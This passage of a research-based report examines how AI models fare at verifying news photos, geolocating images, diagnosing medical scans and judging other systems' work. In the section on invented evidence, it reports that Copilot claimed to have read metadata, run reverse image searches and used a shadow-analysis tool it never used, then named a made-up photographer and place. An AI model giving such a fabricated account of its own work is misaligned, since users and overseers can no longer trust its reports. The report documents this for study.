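| Also the model's own summary of the image's context | 73.7 | 68.9 |
| Also web pages from a reverse image search | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| Also the correct context, from fact-checkers' articles | 88.9 | 84.1 |

The context consists of facts such as where and when the picture originated, who is in it and what event it shows. Giving GPT-4o-mini the correct context removed about 60% of its shortfall from a perfect score, so the model lost more points because it lacked the facts than because it misjudged them. The remaining shortfall of about 11 points is closer to an integration gap, although the correct context may sometimes make the verdict so obvious that the model has little to integrate.

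The models' summaries of web pages helped much less than the pages themselves. A system that first writes down its conclusions about a picture and then judges the claim from those notes can therefore do worse than one that judges from the original evidence. Both models are now old, and the leading models of 2026 may summarize better.

As in the Tow Center test, the models did worse on dates than on locations. Few things in a picture show the day it was taken, while a building or a hillside can identify a place for decades.

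### Photographs with no copy online

Reverse image search is much less useful when nobody has published the photograph. In June 2025, Bellingcat, a group of investigators who use publicly available evidence, ran 500 tests of 20 models on 25 of its own holiday photos, with Google Lens for comparison. According to Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT's o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high did better than Google Lens. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a blog post about the results, says they won "but not by much" and that the other models did worse than Lens.

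Bellingcat repeated the test two months later with 24 models and 20 of the photographs, leaving out five that it had published in the meantime. Google's AI Mode came first, according to *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's republication of Bellingcat's report. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. Shown a city street with skyscrapers in the background, o4-mini-high named the street, while GPT-5 Thinking named the wrong country.

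The Tow Center researchers got the opposite result, with GPT-5 ahead of o4-mini-high. This may be because the two tests used different kinds of photographs. Press photographs have copies online, which GPT-5 sometimes found, but a model has to locate an unpublished holiday photo from its contents. Getting better at finding copies doesn't necessarily help with that. Both tests were also small and scored differently, so some of the difference could be chance.

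One holiday photo shows a hotel on the shore at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel just beyond the dunes. Most of the older models identified the right country but answered Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside town, where the Ferris wheel stands on a pier. They recognized the wheel and the coast but missed the wheel's position relative to the shore, which was enough to rule out Scheveningen. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed the beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

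AI Mode runs on a version of Gemini 2.5, yet it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with Deep Research. The search system around a model may therefore matter as much as the model, but Bellingcat did not test the two separately.

#### What fact-checkers use them for

Foeke Postma, who ran the Bellingcat tests, uses the models to interpret details he might miss, such as vegetation, building styles and languages. In the Tow Center test, most of the chatbots could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact spot. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, told the Tow Center that the chatbots' reasoning was often "just a first draft" and was useful when it supplied a clue that someone could check. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, quoted in Willison (2025), compared the change to switching from a hand whisk to an electric one, which makes the work faster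 but still requires someone to check the result.

Chatbots sometimes help only slightly. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published an account of how AI had helped it find where a viral video was filmed. Pixel Envy's *‘How A.I. Helped Locate a Viral Video’s True Origin’ Was by Ignoring A.I.* argues that ChatGPT only supplied coordinates for a place the fact-checkers could already name, and that Google Maps would also have given them those coordinates. People then matched the video to the place.

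Fact-checkers often confirm a guess about where a picture was taken by comparing it with a map or a satellite image. The models that Geng and colleagues tested were not good at this. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of five models, scored 80.8 when it judged whether a picture came from a named place, but 74.4 with a map of the place and 67.5 with a satellite image. The test used only 72 images, but it suggests that these models were better at recognizing a place than at checking a picture against independent evidence.

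### Real or AI-generated?

All ten photographs in the Tow Center test were authentic, but every chatbot labeled at least one AI-generated. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so with six. In some cases, a chatbot called a screenshot of a photograph real and a download of the same photograph AI-generated, or the reverse.

GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza because, it wrote, a thorough reverse search had not found the picture at any reputable outlet or agency, and the press would probably have used such a striking image. This reasoning works only if the search is reliable. A search that often misses published photographs will find nothing for many real pictures as well as for fakes, so an empty result is weak evidence. The error came from both a missing tool and poor weighing of evidence, since GPT-5 treated the failure of its search as evidence about the photograph.

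The Tow Center test cannot measure how well chatbots catch fakes, because a chatbot that called everything real would have made no mistakes on this question. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, describes chatbots accepting fake images as real. One fake showed Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges whose whereabouts were unknown, apparently in Portugal. Google's AI Mode called the picture authentic, but AFP traced it to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator. Gemini and Copilot also accepted a fake picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, which someone had made with Gemini. These are individual cases that journalists found, so they do not show how often chatbots miss fakes.

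A company's chatbot can fail to recognize pictures made by the company's own image generator, because being able to produce a picture does not give a system any record of having produced it. An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. He did not answer when asked why OpenAI usually doesn't tell users this.

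Separate tools can help verify images, but not when a chatbot answers without using them. In July 2025, four months before AFP's report, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Backstory, an experimental tool built on Gemini. It looks for earlier uses of an image online and applies dedicated methods for detecting AI-generated content. OpenAI has since launched an image verification tool, according to iGeeksBlog's *I tested OpenAI’s image verification tool with ChatGPT and Gemini images*.

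In June 2025, NPR (2025) asked several chatbots about pictures that supposedly showed the war between Israel and Iran. Claude replied that it could not authenticate the content. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered that one image was not from that war, but wrongly attributed it to other military operations. A test of only whether the caption was true would have counted both answers as correct.

### Full Fact's list of errors

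In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims it was about to debunk. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim, sent it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models, and asked it again after publishing their article. In August, the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

The published list has 39 entries, 33 from before Full Fact's articles appeared and six from afterwards. Many entries cover several models that got the same question wrong, so the 33 earlier entries alone contain 60 wrong answers.

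About 27 of those 33 concern pictures or videos. In 16 of these, at least one model accepted something fake or fictional as real, such as an AI-generated image of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane or a video game clip of a fighter jet. A model called genuine footage AI-generated in only one entry. The Tow Center found many errors of that kind because all its pictures were genuine, whereas Full Fact was checking claims it expected to debunk. Neither test shows which mistake is more common in ordinary use.

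In most of the other entries, a model gave the wrong location for real footage. Grok and ChatGPT both identified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also named an Israeli news outlet, a date and a street.

Full Fact does not report how many answers it collected, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Sixty wrong answers would be 20% of 300 answers but 2% of 3,000.

#### The companies' objections

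OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer API, which does not behave exactly like the consumer version of ChatGPT. It also objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files.

The second objection is serious, because a model that received only a link may never have seen the picture, which could explain some very odd answers. Asked about an AI-generated image of a political rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale. If the models could not open the links, these errors are evidence that they answer questions about pictures they haven't seen, which is a serious fault but a different one from failing to combine visual clues.

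Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that most people do not use them through a developer channel. It retested the same claims on the Gemini website and reported that the website "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could probably find Full Fact's articles. Some chatbots in the trial had corrected themselves by citing those articles. Chatbots cannot rely on such articles during breaking news, before fact-checkers have published them.

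The age of the models did seem to matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three, appears in seven of the 33 earlier entries, compared with 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison is rough because Full Fact does not say whether it put every question to every model.

Chatbots sometimes still made errors after a fact-check was published. In five of the six later entries, a chatbot repeated an earlier error, such as accepting a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission. In the sixth, Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then stated that he was not the mayor.

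### Invented evidence and misplaced hedges

Copilot gave the most elaborate wrong answer in the Tow Center test. Asked about a picture of an earthquake in Myanmar, it wrote a forensic report in which it claimed to have read the file's metadata, searched for the image with Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, run a Bellingcat tool that analyzes shadows, and consulted US copyright records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on June 23, 2025.

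The uploaded file was a screenshot without any such metadata, and Copilot had made up the other steps too. In this case, it had written what a provenance report usually contains rather than misjudged good evidence. The apparent agreement between several methods made the conclusion look stronger.

In the Tow Center's test, when chatbots correctly called a photograph real, they often hedged with words such as "likely" or "appears to be". Hedging a right answer is not a mistake in itself, but the chatbots also gave some wrong answers confidently, so their wording was a poor guide to which answers to trust. The article gives no count of hedges among right and wrong answers, so it is impossible to say exactly how unreliable the wording was.

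With Deep Research turned on, the chatbots searched for longer, declined to answer less often and expressed less doubt. The extra answers were not necessarily right, because a search can return enough material for an answer without finding anything reliable. Puzhakkal (2025), in *OSINT Pulse*, reports a similar pattern in NewsGuard's audits of chatbots on false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, as chatbots began to search the web, the share of questions they refused to answer fell from 31% to almost none, while the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

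### Confirming a claimed location

In September 2026, Zhang and Wang published tests of five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which are newer than the models that the Tow Center and Full Fact used. They used street photographs from 30 cities and avoided the most famous landmarks. Their tests measured what journalists could only illustrate with examples, including the models' confidence in wrong answers.

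#### A true but vague hint

One set of tests imitated a user who writes "I took this photo near X", where X is a real place 0.5 to 6 kilometers from where the photo was actually taken. The model had to name the city, the area and the building, and could not answer "unknown".

At sites the models usually could not recognize without help, they relied heavily on the hint. When the hint was up to 3 kilometers off, the typical answer was as far from the true location as the hint. At sites they could usually recognize, their answers were much closer to the true location than the hint was. But even at these sites, a hint less than 1.5 kilometers off made Gemini 3.6 Flash about 8 percentage points less accurate than it was with no hint.

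A warning that the user might be wrong raised accuracy by 3.9 points at the recognizable sites and made no significant difference at the others. Zhang and Wang also had three of the models complete a checklist of visual evidence before answering, covering infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, writing and terrain. The models filled it in almost every time, but their accuracy did not change significantly at either kind of site. In the Valencia case, Grok also listed its clues and still reached the wrong conclusion.

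#### True or false within 150 meters

In the other set of tests, a verification task, the model saw a photograph and the name of a place, and had to answer whether the photograph was taken within 150 meters of that place. A ride-hailing company might ask the same question about a driver's photograph of a drop-off. The false claims named places between 150 meters and 6 kilometers from where the photograph was taken.

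A plain accuracy score would be misleading here, because a model that always answered "no" would get every false claim right. Zhang and Wang instead used a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the model accepts false claims as often as true ones, and researchers conventionally treat 1 as the minimum for useful discrimination.

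| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′, place 150–300 m away | d′, place 3–6 km away | False acceptances with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 0.68 | 2.36 | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 0.32 | 1.95 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.51 | 1.13 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 0.24 | 1.07 | 99.5% |
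| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 0.22 | 0.82 | 65.0% |
| All five | 69.9% | 37.7% | 0.33 | 1.20 | 83.8% |

No model could reliably tell the right place from one a street or two away. The five models together had a d′ of 0.33 at that distance, which means they accepted about 58% of false claims and 70% of true ones. The combined result was inconclusive by the criteria Zhang and Wang had set in advance, because d′ did not exceed 1.5 at the longest distance. They attribute this to the large differences between models.

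A false caption on a news photograph is often wrong by far more than 6 kilometers. Zhang and Wang also paired each claim with a photograph from another continent. The models accepted only 5% of these claims, and every model except Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted at most 3.5%. These models would probably reject many captions that name the wrong part of the world, at least for ordinary street scenes. They are much less useful for establishing which building in a neighborhood a photograph shows.

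The models differed most in their stated confidence. Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly accepted 177 claims, all with a confidence of at least 0.8, so a rule that sent answers below that level to a person would have caught none of them. The same rule would have caught about nine in ten of Claude Opus 5's false acceptances. But Claude Opus 5 also rejected more than half of the true claims, so a company relying on it would turn down photographs from many honest drivers.

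## Medical images: findings noted, diagnosis wrong

A radiologist's report usually separates findings from diagnosis. The findings come from local recognition and describe what a scan shows, such as a bright patch on one side of the brain or fluid around a lung. The diagnosis is an overall judgement about which disease best explains them. Because doctors routinely record the two separately, they can look for the stage at which a model went wrong, which is much harder with a news photograph.

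### A hundred wrong answers in neurology

Jing, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, introduced Neural-MedBench, a set of 120 neurology cases with brain scans, patient histories and clinical notes. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and six medical models such as Google's MedGemma. Two neurologists then independently sorted 100 randomly chosen wrong answers by their main cause:

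| Category | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning failure | The model noted the findings correctly but drew the wrong inference | 51% |
| Perceptual failure | The model missed or misread a finding | 27% |
| Visual hallucination | The model reported a finding that was not in the scan | 13% |
| Knowledge gap | The model lacked a medical fact that the diagnosis required | 9% |

Many of the reasoning failures came from weighing evidence badly. A brain MRI produces several kinds of image. A bright area on one kind, called FLAIR, has many possible causes. Another kind, which shows how freely water moves through the tissue, can narrow them down. Models relied too heavily on the bright area and ignored the second image. They also confused old damage with new, or attributed several unrelated lesions to a single disease.

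Jing and colleagues compare the 51% with the 27% and conclude that reasoning limits these models more than perception does, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 51% comes from only 100 answers, so the margin of error runs from about 41% to 61%. Invented findings are also perceptual failures, and counting them as such raises the perceptual share from 27% to 40%. The team also selected cases for diagnostic complexity and removed those that were trivial for baseline models, which made reasoning errors likely to be common. The 51% is not an integration gap either, because it describes only wrong answers and not how often the models read the findings correctly overall.

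The cases were hard for doctors too. On the most straightforward diagnoses, senior physicians got 12 of 30 right and GPT-5 got 11. In the multi-step consultations, GPT-5 scored 19.5% and doctors 15%, although the paper states that clinicians consistently outperform the models. If experts reach the reference diagnosis only 40% of the time, a neurologist might also have drawn some of the models' wrong inferences.

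Other researchers blame perception. *RadSight* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1.13 million samples and reports that existing medical models fail to capture even a lesion's location, size and density. The two results are compatible because noting that a lesion exists may count as a correct finding even if the model is wrong about its size.

### What a written explanation can hide

The two neurologists agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. But they judged what the answers contained, which may differ from what caused the errors. The models had also received clinical notes, so a finding in an answer could have come from the notes instead of the scan. A model's internal states may also contain a finding that the model reports as absent.

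Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open models whether chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which often appears as a thin line at the lung's edge. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B answered "no" for all 432 X-rays with a pneumothorax, and gave fluent, specific explanations. In one explanation, Qwen described the clear space that a collapsed lung would leave, then wrote that it was absent.

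A probe could detect the collapsed lung from both models' internal states, even though their answers read as missed findings. Kale and Bajwa conclude, subject to the usual limits of probes, that the models represented the finding weakly and also failed to use that representation in their answers.

In a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung, the two models again missed all 432, including the 144 largest, so small or doubtful lesions do not explain the failure. Lingshu, a medical model built on Qwen2.5-VL, found 67% of the cases in the first dataset and 86% in the second. On an equal mix of X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, Qwen's internal confidence averaged 97.6%, although its accuracy was 50%.

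Some details seem to be missing from a model's internal states. *MedProb* (2026) describes questions on which both the model's written answer and a probe of those states fail, such as whether a brain lesion has a bright ring around it.

Experts may not agree on the cause of a model's error when the model gives no explanation. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, two radiologists sorted 22 cases, nearly all of them wrong yes-or-no answers, by likely cause. They chose the same category for only seven, a kappa of 0.078. The sample is small, but it suggests that the neurologists' high agreement depended on having an explanation to classify.

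*MedEvo* (2026) distinguishes findings that the model never described from those it described but left out of its reasoning. This distinction can help because the first error calls for re-examining that part of the scan, while the second calls for adding the omitted finding back into the reasoning.

### Radiology's Last Exam

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, compared five chatbots with doctors on 50 difficult cases. Each case consisted of X-ray, CT or MRI images with a single unambiguous diagnosis, and nobody received a patient history. An exact diagnosis scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5. The researchers tested the chatbots in August 2025, with their reasoning modes on:

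| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists (four) | 83% |
| Radiology trainees (four) | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The trainees' 45% score is doubtful, because the paper also reports that they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. No average of those three scores can be 45%, and weighting them by the number of cases gives 56%.

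Longer reasoning made almost no difference, as with the simple shapes in BlindTest. GPT-5 scored 25% at low effort and 26% at high effort through OpenAI's developer interface, while average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

#### Types of error

Radiologists and cognitive psychologists read the chatbots' displayed reasoning and listed the types of error. Some errors were perceptual. For example, GPT-5 missed a swelling where the ureter enters the bladder, reported cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. Other errors came after the model had noted something correctly.

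Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before considering the alternatives. In a case of Joubert's syndrome, a rare brain malformation, GPT-5 identified an abnormality in the pons, part of the brainstem. It diagnosed central pontine myelinolysis, a different disease affecting that area, and stopped with the words "no further explanations needed". In another case, the correct diagnosis was an underdeveloped thigh bone. GPT-5 first assumed that both hips were displaced, briefly noted signs of the correct diagnosis, and then returned to its original assumption. Both errors resemble the early commitment described in the theory section.

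A conclusion can also contradict the model's own findings. Datta and colleagues call this findings-summary discordance. GPT-5 reported a narrow heart, a flattened diaphragm and overinflated lungs on a chest X-ray, then concluded that the X-ray was normal. This type of error is the easiest to identify from text, because readers can see the contradiction without knowing what happened inside the model.

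The test itself may have caused one of the errors. GPT-5 found two abnormal connections between bones in a foot but named only one in its diagnosis, probably because the prompt asked for a single, specific answer.

In the published reasoning, the models also sometimes stated wrong conclusions firmly. For a CT scan of a hernia through the abdominal wall, the five chatbots gave five different diagnoses, none of them a hernia. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it had "concluded with certainty" that the patient had an omental infarction, which is damage to the fatty tissue in the abdomen. GPT-5 referred to a previous diagnosis of Crohn's disease, though the prompt contained no medical history.

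Datta and colleagues do not report how often each type of error occurred, and they illustrate the types only with GPT-5. They do describe perceptual errors, especially missed findings, as prevalent, which would reverse the neurologists' ranking. Without counts, readers cannot tell whether the two studies disagree.

#### Two months later

In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues gave Google's new model, Gemini 3 Pro, the same 50 cases and the same prompt in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. It scored 51% through a web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the developer interface. Both results were well above GPT-5's 30% but well below the radiologists' 83%. Whether Gemini 3 Pro beat the trainees depends on which trainee figure is correct. If they scored 56%, the web result was below theirs and the developer-interface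 average was about equal.

Some of the improvement came from better findings, as an appendicitis case shows. GPT-5 did not reliably locate the appendix and wavered between Crohn's disease and intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Gemini 3 Pro located the appendix, described its swelling and the inflamed fat around it, ruled out five alternatives and gave the right diagnosis. Its reasoning was also more orderly.

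### Scoring confidence as well as accuracy

The first version of RadLE could not test whether models could identify answers that might be wrong, because its prompt ruled out any statement of uncertainty. The same laboratory, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, released RadLE 2.0 in 2026. This version has models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and allows them to answer "I don't know". It has 200 cases, and the first results cover 16 models.

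The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a scoring system in which a high-confidence right answer earns full points, a high-confidence wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum for 200 cases is 2,000 points, so full points must be 10 per case.

Suppose a model answers all 200 cases at the highest confidence and gets 120 right. It earns 1,200 points and loses 800, so it scores 400. A second model gives the same answers except in 80 cases, where it replies "I don't know". It would have got 20 of those right and 60 wrong, so it finishes with 100 right answers, 20 wrong ones and a score of 800. That is twice the first model's score, even though its accuracy is 50% rather than 60%.

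The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A reader who always answered at the highest confidence would need to be right about 75% of the time to match the radiologists' score and about 69% of the time to match the model's.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists' accuracy. Yet it finished at least 230 points behind them on the main score, so much of that difference must come from high confidence in wrong answers or from poor choices about when to abstain. Better calibration could raise its score without improving its diagnoses. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognizing which cases to pass to a person. Open-weight and specialized medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. According to the laboratory, several models would have scored much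 better by abstaining more often.

The scoring has weaknesses too. Under the threshold rule, equal gains and losses make answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, which seems low for a diagnosis that might lead to surgery. The Decoder does not give the points for intermediate confidence levels. If gains and losses rise in proportion to stated confidence, a reader who is 60% sure would expect 2 points from claiming full confidence and only 1 from claiming half. Such a rule would reward readers for deciding well when to answer, but not for honestly stating how sure they are.

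Professionals can be overconfident too. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew-language article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital. On difficult X-rays, only about 37% of the professionals' diagnoses were correct, but their confidence was still very high.

### Right answers that do not depend on the scan

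A model can give the right answer without using the image. The chest X-ray study, published in June 2026, tested this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding.

The researchers kept each question the same and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. For example, if the first X-ray showed fluid around the lung and the replacement did not, a correct "yes" should become "no". An ideal reader would change 100% of its correct answers when the new X-ray called for a different answer, and none when it did not.

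| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed, finding differs | Correct answers changed, finding is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text, which receives no image | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

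MedGemma-27B-text received only the questions, yet it was more accurate than two models that received the X-rays. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings, so it scored 91.8% on one group of 452 questions where the finding was always present. LLaVA-Med-7B received the images but answered "yes" every time. When the X-ray was replaced with another, Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether or not the new X-ray showed the same finding.

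The first three models in the table used the images, but when the evidence should have reversed their correct answers, they kept about half of them. Their accuracy therefore overstates how much they relied on the X-ray. The questions concern single findings, so the study does not measure how models combine findings into a diagnosis. But it shows that a correct finding in a model's answer may be a guess based on the question.

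#### Covering the evidence

The researchers also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the correct answers from the three models that used the images. Blacking out an area of the same size in a corner changed only between 3% and 10%, so some answers depended on the marked regions.

An answer that stays the same after the blackout is not necessarily a guess, because other parts of the X-ray may also contain evidence. When two radiologists took the same test, one changed 38.4% of previously correct answers and the other only 13.3%. The markings were also imperfect. Two radiologists checked 120 of them, and one rated only 58 as accurate and the other only 47.

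The models were no more confident when their correct answers depended on the marked region. Qwen3-VL-32B's internal confidence averaged 82.3% for those answers and 93.5% for correct answers that did not depend on it. One harmless explanation is that findings visible in several places make an answer both more certain and less dependent on any one region. Even so, high confidence did not show that the model had used the evidence a radiologist would point to.

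#### Stronger models on medical exams

All the systems in that study were open-weight, and stronger models may rely more on images. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on exams for entry to specialist training. The best score was 94.8% correct on 839 questions. The odds of a correct answer were about a third as high on questions with images, and about a ninth as high when the researchers withheld the images. This suggests that the images helped, but that questions with images were still harder for these models than the other questions.

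### Hard cases and ordinary practice

RadLE's scores do not show how often a chatbot would misread an ordinary scan, because its makers deliberately chose difficult cases. They warn that the results may not apply to routine work, where common conditions are probably easier to recognize. Question format also affects scores. Datta and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on exam-style radiology cases, statistically matching expert radiologists.

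Ordinary practice is harder than RadLE in some ways. A radiologist may have to search hundreds of images from one CT scan, compare them with earlier scans and take account of the patient's history. RadLE skips most of that work because someone has already picked out the images that show the problem. It also excludes cases with several plausible diagnoses, which are common in hospitals and where combining evidence matters most.

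*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares 360 published teaching cases, many of them rare diseases, with 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital, scoring diagnoses from 0 to 3. The closed models did worse on the routine cases, with o3 falling from 1.14 to 0.79. Some open models did better on them, including InternVL3-78B, which rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Translating the Chinese patient histories into English did not improve any model's score, so language does not explain the closed models' decline. The teaching cases were public, so some may have been in the closed models' training data.

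In the same study, the models' scores depended on the choice of images. Adding images selected by a radiologist improved all ten models' scores compared with the patient history alone. When given the complete scans of the routine cases at the full frame rate, all eight models that could process them scored 5% to 31% lower than with the selected images.

Test sets also contain far more disease than a clinic might see. In the chest X-ray study, half the X-rays in the test set had the finding. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on this set, while the eight systems scored 50% to 73%. On X-rays without the finding, the systems that used the images answered "yes" at least 40% of the time. Suppose a model with a 40% false-alarm rate catches 90% of real cases and reads 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which have the finding. It would correctly flag 45 X-rays and wrongly flag 380, so about one in nine of its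 positive answers would be right.

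## Models as judges of other systems' work

In the medical studies, doctors graded the models' answers. There is too much AI output for people to grade most of it, so developers often use another model as the judge. A judge model may score a description of a photograph, check whether a generated image matches its prompt, or review screenshots from a software agent (a program that operates a computer for someone) to decide whether the agent finished its task.

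### What depends on the verdict

Suppose an agent has to buy the cheapest opaque phone case in an online shop. It searches for "opaque phone case", opens the first result and pays. A judge may describe each step correctly and still approve the purchase, even though the agent never compared prices.

A judge's correct observations are of little use when its verdict is wrong, because the next program usually acts on the verdict alone. Developers use verdicts to rank models, select training data, and provide rewards in reinforcement learning. A wrongly approved run can enter the training data as an example of good work, and an agent that receives a "success" verdict has no reason to try again. Wrongly rejecting a good run wastes it, which is usually a smaller loss.

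### Deliberately damaged outputs

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tests what judges miss by deliberately damaging good image descriptions and good generated images. Of its 4,089 items, 3,097 contain one of 39 kinds of damage, and the other 992 contain harmless changes such as a paraphrase. In one description strawberries became raspberries, and in another a lamppost gained a pedestrian signal that was not in the picture. The damaged images include shadows that point towards the light and a shop sign with a misspelled word. Human reviewers removed errors that were too obvious.

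The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. They scored one output at a time, chose the better of two, or scored an output against a correct reference. Some prompts also listed separate qualities to assess, such as accuracy and completeness. The table gives the range across the four judges.

| Grading format | Damaged descriptions missed | Damaged images missed |
|---|---|---|
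| Score one output | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| Score one output on separate qualities | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| Choose the better of two | 13–23% | 32–36% |
| Choose the better of two on separate qualities | 12–16% | 18–26% |
| Score against a reference | 15–22% | 22–30% |

When judges scored descriptions one at a time, they had the most trouble with wrong objects, colors and positions, and with semantic errors, such as "sari" in place of "kimono". In generated images, they most often missed violations of physics and common sense. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it generally made the judges worse at comparing outputs.

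A "miss" in the first two rows means that the score stayed the same after the damage. Any change counts as a detection, which overstates the judges' ability because their scores also changed after harmless edits. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored descriptions one at a time, they changed their scores almost as often after harmless edits as after damage. The difference was less than four percentage points under every prompt, so many of their apparent detections may be noise. Comparisons have a similar weakness, since judges usually picked a winner even when both outputs were equally good. But when they assessed separate qualities, they chose the undamaged description in at least 84% of pairs, more often than they could have by guessing.

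The miss rates do not apply to ordinary errors, which are often less subtle. About a tenth of the damaged descriptions contain nothing false and have only lost detail, for example by calling a Tesla a "vehicle", so a judge could reasonably leave their scores unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest miss rate in most settings, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote both the original and the damaged descriptions.

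#### Errors described but not penalized

Judges sometimes described an error and still gave a good score. Khan and colleagues used a second model to check the Gemini judge's explanations for any mention of a mistake. Counting those mentions as detections improved the results only slightly, though more for single scores than for comparisons. They conclude that judges "often" recognize errors without penalizing them, but their analysis supports "sometimes". In most of the misses, the explanation did not mention the error, so the judge had probably not noticed it. An integration gap can therefore account for only a small part of these failures.

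### Agreement bias

To judge an agent, a model must follow a series of screenshots and actions. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave judges about 1,300 such runs, from tasks on websites and in desktop programs. The correct verdicts came from scripts with access to the state of the website or computer. The researchers first fixed faults in some of these scripts.

The judges often approved failed runs, a tendency Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. Across 14 model set-ups, they recognized 80% to 96% of the successful runs but only 34% to 78% of the failed ones. The bias appeared even when the judge and the agent came from different model families. GPT-5 did best but still approved 22% of failed runs.

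The judges' written reasoning often made their verdicts worse, because they used it to justify what the agent had done. One agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It put the first search result in the cart without sorting the list or checking out, and the judge rated the run a success. Another agent gave an answer that nothing in its run supported, and the judge accepted it.

Common remedies did not help much. On the website tasks, a judge that reasoned in writing caught 47% of failures, and one that did not caught 44%. Taking a majority vote over several judgements raised this only to 48%. Voting corrects occasional errors, but single judgements of failed runs were wrong about half the time, so the majority was often wrong too. Removing the "partial success" option, which left only "success" and "failure", lowered the figure to 36%.

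#### Stating what success looks like first

The researchers' own remedy splits the judgement into two steps. The model first receives the task and the opening screenshot, and writes down what a successful run would involve. It then receives the whole run together with its own description, and gives the verdict. In the notation used earlier for generated text:

step 1: p(description of success | task, first screenshot)

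step 2: p(verdict | task, whole run, description of success)

For the phone case, the first step might produce "sort by price, check that the case is opaque, buy the cheapest one that qualifies". The agent's run cannot influence this description, because the model writes it before seeing the run. A judge that sees everything at once can adjust its criteria for success to fit what the agent did.

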